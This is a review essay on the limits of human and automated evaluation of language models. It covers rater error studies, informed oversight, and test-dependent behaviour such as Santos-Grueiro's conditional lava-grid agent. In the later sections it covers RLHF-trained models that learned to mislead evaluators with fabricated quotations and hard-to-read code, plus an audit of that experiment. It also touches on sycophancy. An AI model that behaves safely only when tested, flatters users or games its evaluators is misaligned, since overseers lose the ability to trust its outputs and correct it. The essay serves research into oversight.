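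The proof shows how a weak observer can check a strong program. Counting all the groups of ten people in a large network who all know one another is very slow, but the total can be worked out from the number of such groups of nine among each person's acquaintances. A board that cannot count groups of ten can therefore ask the program for the counts of nine and see whether they agree with its count of ten. Other observers check the counts of nine in the same way, and so on down to groups small enough to count directly.

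This works because the board chooses its questions after it sees the case. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the board asks its questions in advance and keeps only a short summary, it gains essentially nothing beyond seeing the program's estimates. They regard their results as scientific grounds for letting auditors run their own queries on risk-scoring programs, because historical predictions alone allow only weaker tests.

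The comparison with language models is imperfect in several ways. The medical board has real outcomes to compare with, while a rater judging an essay or a piece of advice often has no reference answer. In the theory, each level of access includes the powers of the levels below, and observers who read the code get more computing resources as the code gets longer. But people's reading speed does not increase with model size, and someone with access to billions of internal numbers may learn less from them than from a few well-chosen prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much internal access helps in practice.

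Raters' approval also has a different purpose from the board's verdict. Dwork and colleagues distinguish tests, where a higher pass rate is better, from distinguishers, where the aim is to match the pass rate of the real thing. RLHF uses approval as a test. If raters approve 80% of human experts' answers and 97% of a model's, the model scores higher. The 17-point gap also shows that the model's answers differ from the experts' in some way, but we can't tell from the raters' verdicts alone whether they are better or only look better.

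### Observers that catch different faults

Observers can't always be ranked from weak to strong, because each of two observers may catch what the other misses. According to *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019), human evaluation fails to catch models that simply copy from their training data. Perplexity, a standard statistical measure, is based on how improbable a model considers text that people wrote. It therefore penalises a model for missing much of what people write but hardly penalises occasional nonsense, which human raters can catch.

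The logarithmic penalty can barely change even when a model gets much worse. If a good model is altered so that half its answers are gibberish, the probability it gives to any human-written answer falls by half at most. This adds no more than 0.69 to the penalty for the whole answer, or about 0.0014 per word if the answer is 500 words long. A reader would notice the gibberish within a few answers.

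Hashimoto and colleagues combined human and statistical evaluation in a measure called HUSE, which estimates the lowest error rate anyone could achieve when guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a sentence. With equal numbers of human and machine sentences, this rate is (1 − advantage)/2 for the best possible observer. On summaries and casual dialogue, HUSE detected a lack of variety that human evaluation alone had missed. HUSE also fell when the researchers used techniques that improve individual outputs, because these reduced variety.

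A more intelligent observer may still lack the information needed to judge an AI system's work. Paul Christiano calls this the *informed oversight problem*. In the example that motivated it, an overseer wants an AI system to create original art but cannot tell original work from plagiarism. The system needs only one picture to copy, but to detect the copying, the overseer would have to search through every picture the system might have used.

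*Informed oversight*, a page from the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a general condition under which maximising the overseer's score is equivalent, from the system's point of view, to maximising true quality. The condition is that the score is an "efficient" estimate relative to the system, which roughly means that the system cannot predict in which direction the score will be wrong. Even a smarter overseer's score can fail this condition, because the system has information about how it produced the output. Access to the system's reasoning would help only if the overseer could understand it.

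### Single outputs and whole distributions

Some properties belong to a model's outputs as a group. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the statements it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A rater who finds one of those statements wrong learns little, because one in ten should be. Suppose one model's "90% sure" statements are right 90% of the time and another's only 75%. A person who checks one statement has an advantage of 0.15 in telling the models apart. Checking 100 statements from the same model raises the advantage to about 0.96.

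A rater may be unable to judge a model's variety from a single output. Suppose one model picks uniformly at random from 1,000 jokes and another always tells the same one of those jokes. A rater who hears one joke, and doesn't know which joke the repetitive model tells, has an advantage of 0. Hearing two jokes from the same model raises the advantage to 0.999, because the varied model tells the same joke twice only 1 time in 1,000.

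In cryptography, if an efficient observer can tell two sources apart from many samples, another can usually do so from one. Goldreich proves that the second observer keeps at least the original advantage divided by the number of samples. This observer generates the remaining samples itself from the two sources, which a rater with one joke and no access to the models cannot do.

Developers can sometimes measure a property of a group of outputs by pooling judgements of single ones. If they record the stated confidence of each answer and whether it was right, the totals show how well calibrated the model is. They can also train for calibration one answer at a time, by penalising the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On average, this penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true frequency of right answers. Both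 methods require a way to establish which answers were right.

Variety is harder to train in this way. RLHF averages the scores of single answers, so the average stays the same if a model replaces a mix of equally good jokes with just one of them, repeated. If one joke scores even slightly higher than the rest, repeating it gives the highest average. The KL penalty discourages this, but the score itself does not reward variety. A rater who compares two jokes may notice that they are nearly identical, but can only choose one or call a tie.

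People can judge variety when they see several outputs together. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had crowdworkers read a context and rate how diverse a set of responses to it was. They gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality. To counter this, the researchers first had them rate the quality of one response, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Workers also had difficulty with sets of more than ten responses.

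Someone who reads ten outputs can miss a serious lack of variety. If a model draws evenly from only 100 stories, ten outputs will contain a repeat 37% of the time. A program that compares every pair among 100 outputs would find about 50 matching pairs on average for this model, and about 0.5 for a model that draws evenly from 10,000 stories.

### Models that react to signs of a test

The examples so far assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops this assumption. The paper concerns *behavioural evaluation*, which means judging a model only by its outputs and actions. Its main theorem makes three assumptions:

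- The evaluator observes the model in a limited set of situations.
- The model's behaviour can depend on signs that tend to accompany tests, such as the format of a prompt.
- At least two possible models behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

No analysis of the test results can therefore determine which of those models the evaluator has. Good behaviour only narrows the possibilities to a set of models, which Santos-Grueiro calls the *indistinguishability set*. This set may include one model that is safe everywhere and another that is safe only under test. An observer who sees only the test results has an advantage of exactly 0 in telling these two apart.

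The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Even if a model could not react to signs of testing, a limited set of tests would leave other situations unchecked. If the model can react, the problem is worse, because it will keep behaving well in more tests of the same kind.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that must cross a 10-by-10 grid without touching lava. During tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. The robust agent avoids the lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while the conditional agent takes the safe path only when there are enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the conditional agent in 48.4%.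 Santos-Grueiro specified both agents' behaviour in advance, so the simulation does not show how often training produces conditional agents. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would have found the problem quickly.

The paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and ordinary use. Let V be the advantage of the best possible observer in telling the two settings apart from the model's actions. Then

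V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the information that the model's surroundings give it about which setting it is in, measured with natural logarithms. A cue that lets the model guess the setting correctly 55% of the time carries about 0.005 units of information, so V can be at most 0.10. Making tests resemble ordinary use therefore narrows the possible gap. But the limit applies to behaviour overall, and rare failures can fit within it. With this little information, a harmful action could still occur in 1% of ordinary cases and never under test.

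Santos-Grueiro accepts that testing is indispensable for assessing capabilities and filtering out incompetent systems, and that benchmarks validly measure performance in the situations they cover. The paper does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result or claim that good behaviour implies deception.

The paper includes a small language model that switches between two harmless behaviours, to prove that such a model can exist. With the original cues, the model produced the intended behaviour every time. With reworded cues, it did so in only 15.9% of cases, partly because it often failed to produce a valid response. Santos-Grueiro argues that this model counts against the idea that training's bias towards simple solutions will rule out test-dependent behaviour. The model does show that such behaviour is possible, but because it was built for the purpose, it cannot show how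 often ordinary training would lead to it.

Evidence from inside a model could distinguish two candidate models that give the same answers by different computations. Santos-Grueiro recommends looking for such evidence but does not claim that current tools are good enough for robust guarantees. Activations recorded during tests cover only the tested situations. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine how it will respond in every situation, but working out those responses from the weights may be far beyond any available observer.

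### Whether an undetectable difference matters

A difference that no available observer can detect may not matter. Goldreich opens his primer with Leibniz's principle that indistinguishable things are identical, and he can justify treating pseudorandom sequences as if they were truly random. If an efficient program uses a pseudorandom generator in place of coin tosses, no efficient user can find inputs for which the results noticeably differ. If one could, the user and the program together would form an efficient observer that distinguishes the generator from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

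This argument works because everyone who uses the sequence belongs to the class of observers that cannot tell it from coin tosses. A model's answer, however, can have effects beyond the raters who judge it. A wrong dose can harm a patient even if no rater could have noticed the error, and thieves can exploit a security flaw that every reviewer missed. The objection holds for differences that have no effect outside the class of observers, such as a change in a model's internal calculations that never changes an output.

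A difference may also become detectable later. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor may appear to match reality perfectly in the existing records, then fail once the records contain more about each person. The extra information may even be easy to collect. Developers can then correct the predictor against the new, stronger observers. Dwork and colleagues argue that this can happen only a limited number of times, because every significant gain in detection allows a correction that brings the predictor closer to the truth. The conditional agent's fault became visible as soon as some of the guardrails disappeared, without any better instrument.

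Ignoring undetected differences is especially risky when a model is trained on the observer's judgements. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI agents for safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which would make past detection rates misleading. Suppose reviewers catch 16 of the 20 mistakes in a batch of reports, or 80%, and training then eliminates the kinds of mistake they catch. The next batch still contains the other four, but reviewers find nothing, and anyone who still assumes an 80% detection rate will conclude that the reports are almost free of mistakes. Consulting more AI agents may not reveal these four, because agents with shared weights and training data may, the same paper warns, produce more closely correlated outputs than human researchers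 would.

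## Measurements of human raters: which errors they miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made an early comparison of raters' verdicts on the outputs of modern language models with a more careful check of the same outputs. They started with the simpler question of how much each kind of error lowers raters' overall scores.

The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, such as bad grammar, repetition, refusal to answer, false statements and misrepresenting the request. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how far the score fell when each error was present. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresenting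 the request lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, too few for a fair test.

Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they did not mind them or because they did not notice them. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because crowdworkers also marked the errors, and they agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. Unreliable marks make an error look less important than it is. Either way, the overall score was a poor guide to whether an answer was true.

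The researchers also included some answers to a different request. Crowdworkers correctly scored these lower in over 97% of cases. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression had apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

### Confident, agreeable and warm answers

In their other experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 outputs by giving the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Because these instructions might also change how many errors a model makes, the three researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

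The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported more errors than usual, while the researchers found fewer, probably because these answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

The researchers had no special expertise in the subjects of the answers, and they knew what they were testing. They describe their labels as useful but not strictly unbiased. The comparison therefore measures what careful checking adds to quick checking, though the researchers' expectations may have influenced the result.

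Across the outputs, perceived assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, but this doesn't show which causes which. Confident wording may make an answer seem better, or raters may perceive confidence in answers they already like. A model may also write more confidently on subjects it answers well. The hidden instructions provide slightly better evidence that tone affects ratings, because assertive instructions raised quality scores a little and cautious ones produced the worst-rated answers. But the instructions also changed the length and content of the answers.

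Raters also tend to favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, as summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). On a matter of opinion, there may be no error to miss, and a rater who shares the user's view may sincerely think the agreeable answer is correct. But when the user is mistaken, this preference favours an answer that goes along with the mistake over one that corrects it. It is a plausible source of the flattery in released chatbots.

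Warmth is harder to assess because people can disagree about which standard is better. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowdworkers with trained experts. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 measures of empathy, and agreement between the two groups was low, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts applied formal frameworks that the crowdworkers had never studied, so some of the difference may reflect different ideas of what empathy is. It isn't obvious that the experts' idea better predicts whether a reply comforts the person reading it.

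### Choices that raters don't remember or repeat

All these comparisons assume that raters have a preference to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a trick psychologists had used with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, they were shown the response they had picked and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labelled as their selection. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

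One participant had chosen a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not an estimate of how many errors raters miss, because noticing a swap and noticing an error are different abilities. To notice a swap, participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just chosen, since the page showed only one response and gave no label. To notice an error, a rater has to judge the text itself. A rater could spot a wrong dose, choose the correct answer, and soon forget its exact wording, while another could remember the choice perfectly without ever having noticed that the dose was wrong. The swaps also came after participants had made their choices, and ordinary rating involves no swaps.

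Wu's study may also overstate how many swaps participants failed to notice, because it counted a swap as detected only if the participant said so in the written explanation. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

The experiment does cast doubt on using written explanations to check raters. Participants wrote as much, and took as long, when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining their own. The experiment also suggests that many preferences were weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time.

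Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings express no preference at all. Among people who had rated the same thing more than once, they found one who had scored an exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Other examples come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of these prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. Three pairs are a small basis for estimating a general rate, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

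Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave prompts harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half did, so the inconsistency in this dataset was not just random noise.

According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters switches the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix supports a smaller figure. In its simulations of five-rater panels, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The published figure may be the sum of these, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. But the 11 changes came from removing the consistent raters, so 11.3% is the better estimate of the effect the abstract describes. The rate is probably lower still for everyday prompts, because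 the dataset deliberately favours borderline cases.

We also cannot tell from the analysis which half of the raters was right. Raters who miss the same errors will agree with one another and give the same judgements a week later, so selecting for consistency would not remove those errors.

### Factual errors in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured missed errors more directly, in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Their first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers. The students and researchers had to find at least one source to guide them. Annotators rated each answer as a whole and then checked it section by section, and OpenAI's GPT-5 checked the same sections. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of them,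 the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

An individual annotator caught about 21% of the errors by the medical experts' standard and 20% by the fact-checkers'. Annotators missed errors much more often than they raised false alarms, and 87% of the errors they reported were also errors by the experts' standard. All three groups of annotators caught few errors, so medical training alone was not enough.

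Many of the missed errors were serious. The medical experts saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgements. They said they needed to do more research before deciding in 12% of judgements.

The experts' judgements were also an imperfect standard, since two experts reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. Reviewers counted some faults that the annotators' instructions had not covered, such as bad citations and missing information, which makes the annotators look worse than they were. But an error that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 reported would usually not have reached a reviewer, which makes the annotators look better. The 20% figure is a rough one for long medical answers and does not necessarily apply to other tasks.

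Preference training usually asks raters to judge a whole answer, and these overall ratings revealed even fewer of the errors. Of the answers that had three or more sections and received the highest possible average rating for accuracy, most had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half of their sections.

Even so, a detection rate of 20% can give training a useful signal. Suppose one of two answers contains a factual error, and raters who notice it always pick the correct answer while those who miss it pick at random. The correct answer then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of the comparisons, and a reward model will learn to score it about 0.4 points higher. But if the wrong answer reads better, raters who miss the error will tend to choose it. If they choose it more than 62.5% of the time, the wrong answer wins overall. An advantage of about half a point in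 apparent quality is enough to produce that result, so a modest preference for confident prose could cancel out the effect of the raters who noticed the error.

Which errors are caught also depends on how developers combine raters' verdicts. If five raters each independently notice an error 20% of the time, at least one of them will notice it 67% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 6% of the time. In the medical data, all the annotators agreed that a section contained an error in just six cases.

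Weak raters can also make a better observer look useless. When Cecil and Freedman treated only the annotators' unanimous verdicts as correct, 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. After the experts reviewed the disputed sections, 90% did. The 90% is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5's own reports helped decide which sections the experts reviewed. New runs of GPT-5 did worse, but still caught far more errors than an individual annotator.

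Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Medical experts reviewed a sample of sections in which GPT-5 had reported an error and the original annotators had not. They confirmed an error in 78% of these sections. The confirmed errors ranged from a detail about types of cheese to a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis. But the original annotators had focused on possible harm to patients, so they may have skipped some of the minor errors on purpose.

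### Why raters miss errors

Raters miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others. None of these studies varied raters' pay, so the last column of the table is inference.

| Cause | More time | More expertise | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited time | Helps if raters use it to check more | Makes checking faster | Helps if it pays for longer reviews |
| Missing knowledge | Helps if raters can look things up | Helps | Helps if it attracts experts |
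| No access to the evidence | Does not help | May help raters suspect a fault | Does not help |
| Lapses of attention | Helps if raters take breaks or check again | Uncertain | May help |
| Taste for a style | Uncertain | Helps if training covers it | Little reason to expect an effect |

Raters are often short of both time and knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code in which other contractors had planted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer bugs than an AI model did.

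McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to short reviews, because contractors working alone made few comments despite the time they spent. The next most important cause was a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of some bugs. Fifty minutes was evidently enough time to write more comments, so a longer deadline would not have fully solved the problem. A checklist or a required test for each function might have helped more.

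Raters are also limited by the evidence they can access. The medical experts who needed more research could in principle have looked up the answer, but the rater in the CUDA example could not, and needed a better record of what the AI system did.

Lapses of attention probably explain some of the inconsistent ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, without offering data, that stressful working conditions may also change what raters prefer. If they are right, raters who share a workplace and a schedule might all shift in the same direction.

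Raters' preference for a style may be the hardest cause of missed errors to remove, because they don't experience it as a mistake. Developers can ask for separate accuracy and style scores, but in the study by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone misled crowdworkers even though they were marking factual errors separately. Requiring a source for each claim would probably work better than telling raters to ignore tone.

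### Practice, expertise and larger panels

Raters can get better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The participants came from an online platform, had no special training in fact-checking, and could search the web. On a set of 1,918 sentences, 75.1% of individual ratings were correct. In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained more practice, 82.7% were correct. Practice may not explain the whole gain, because better raters may have been more likely to stay in the pool.

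In the earlier round, using the majority verdict of about five or six raters per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller than this, which suggests that many raters misjudged the same sentences. Some of these apparent errors may have been mistakes in the reference labels, which came from other human raters.

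Specialists can see faults that other people miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged AI answers to questions about their own papers. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. A model developer could tell that the answer lacked important detail, but the scientist knew that it left out the main initial test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the array, and that it got the order of events wrong.

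Even the scientists overlooked some subtle fabrications and citation errors, though they readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers. A structured list of 20 kinds of error appeared to help them find what they had missed. Only ten scientists tried the list, in observation sessions and interviews, and the study does not measure how many more errors they caught. It still suggests that giving raters such a list could improve their checking for much less than the cost of a second specialist.

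### Help from AI critics, evidence and debate

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on faults in code, and it outperformed the company's contractors at reviewing code. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They also caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless".

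Help from an AI critic can make reviewers depend on it for what to look at. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Reviewers who work this way can filter out the critic's false alarms, but they may still miss most of the errors it missed.

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help makes raters more accurate and which makes them too trusting. They built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, better than the human majority. They then focused on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Separate groups of raters checked such sentences while seeing different parts of the fact-checker's output.

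Raters did best when they saw search results together with selected quotations. When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI had misjudged a sentence, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not measurably improve.

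In the later round, when raters had more practice, quotations and search results no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. A developer who tested an assistant once and then kept using it could therefore get worse ratings without noticing.

Overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the sentences on which it had high confidence and a majority of raters with evidence decided the rest. The AI alone reached 87.7%. Dividing the work this way depends on the AI's confidence being a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which it was on these sentences.

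Another approach is to have two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests this with claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Both studies compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer.

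| Questions | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The starting figures for science and technology are low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. A score of 57.6% is a real improvement on where the judges started, but it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The single adviser was also a harsh comparison, because the researchers had it argue for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, whereas a good adviser would usually be right.

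Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related point that the debate had not covered, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the change was far from statistically significant, so the question remains open.

Jain and colleagues found no gain from a one-turn debate between two versions of their fact-checker. Their raters could already search the web, so the arguments may have added little. The debates about science and technology also gave each side three turns, so each could respond to the other's points.

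AI help can introduce its own errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a distinguishing advantage of 0.34. But they seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A developer who recorded only the final ratings would have lost most of what the experts noticed.

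*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against these human labels raised its score for some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had not changed.

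## Training experiments: does optimising for approval make errors harder to spot?

The raters described so far judged models whose training was finished. Training a model on raters' verdicts adds another risk, because the model may make as many mistakes as before but in a form that people find harder to spot. To detect this, researchers need people to judge copies of the model from before and after that training without knowing which is which.

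Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They use the term *U-Sophistry* (U for "unintended") for a model that becomes better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong, without its developers intending this. In *I-Sophistry*, researchers deliberately cause misleading behaviour, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues present their result as U-Sophistry under ordinary training, which later critics dispute.

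### Evaluators before and after training

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question came with two choices, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

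Both policies were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. They first learned to imitate existing answers and programs, and then went through reinforcement learning with one of three reward signals:

- For reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two models.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments like those in the experiment.
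- For programming, there was no reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

The two-test rule approximated the evaluators' judgements well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

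For the human study, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people for reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 students with Python experience for programming. These evaluators served as a *held-out observer*, meaning one that checks a model but has no part in training it. Readers had 3 minutes per question, so they could only skim a 5,000-token passage, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Programmers had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and nobody saw the same question twice.

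The most important measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting.

| Task and reward signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
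| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but a developer who tracked only approval would have recorded an improvement each time. Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

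The error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 76% with the general reward model, 71% with the task-specific one and 90% in programming. The programming figure is the least certain, because it comes from ten people and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

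### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, the starting model defended the wrong answer in general terms. The trained model defended the same answer with quotations that named researchers and gave sums in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues describe these quotations as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the trained model, citing the statistics.

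The starting model's errors were also easier to spot because its arguments were inconsistent. In one case it began by defending one choice and ended by supporting the other, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model argued consistently for one choice, and its logical errors were subtler. Hosking and colleagues had found that crowdworkers miss more factual errors when the tone is assertive, and arguing consistently for one answer may have a similar effect.

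In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test the evaluator wrote. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests and the trained model's only 32.6%. The starting model's program was clearly structured, so the evaluator found the fault by reading it. The trained model's program was too tangled to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests, and the program passed them all.

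In its incorrect programs, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. It also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A model can change in these ways without knowing anything about its evaluators. Training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests. Programs that pass those will often pass other easy tests too, and the evaluators relied on easy tests of their own.

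Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had evaluators judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the flawed rewards. They conclude that the other models learned to mislead because of flaws in the reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself. The reasons for the smaller increase differed between the tasks. Programming evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Reading evaluators were harder to mislead partly because the model, rewarded only for its choice of answer, gave unconvincing explanations, so they often answered that they were unsure.

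### A re-examination of the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes an attempt to build on this work that became an audit of its code. The article appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper a year earlier.

They started with the reading task and the general reward model. Using the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

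Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. During training, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to settle the question. The reward model scored arguments about each story without receiving any of its text.

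In this set-up, the policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it. Accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, the level expected from guessing. Because the model had almost no opportunity to improve, this small change is weak evidence about whether training on approval normally improves correctness.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and had the policy reason before it answered. In a new prompt, they also told the reward model to score the correctness of the answer and the argument, and explained how to recognise quotations that matched the story word for word. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story again.

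| Run | Text for the policy | Text for the reward model | Accuracy before and after training | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Opening of the story | None | About 52% → 50% | Yes, slightly |
| Repaired | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% | No |
| Newer model and prompts, cuts restored | Opening of the story | None | Stayed near chance | No |

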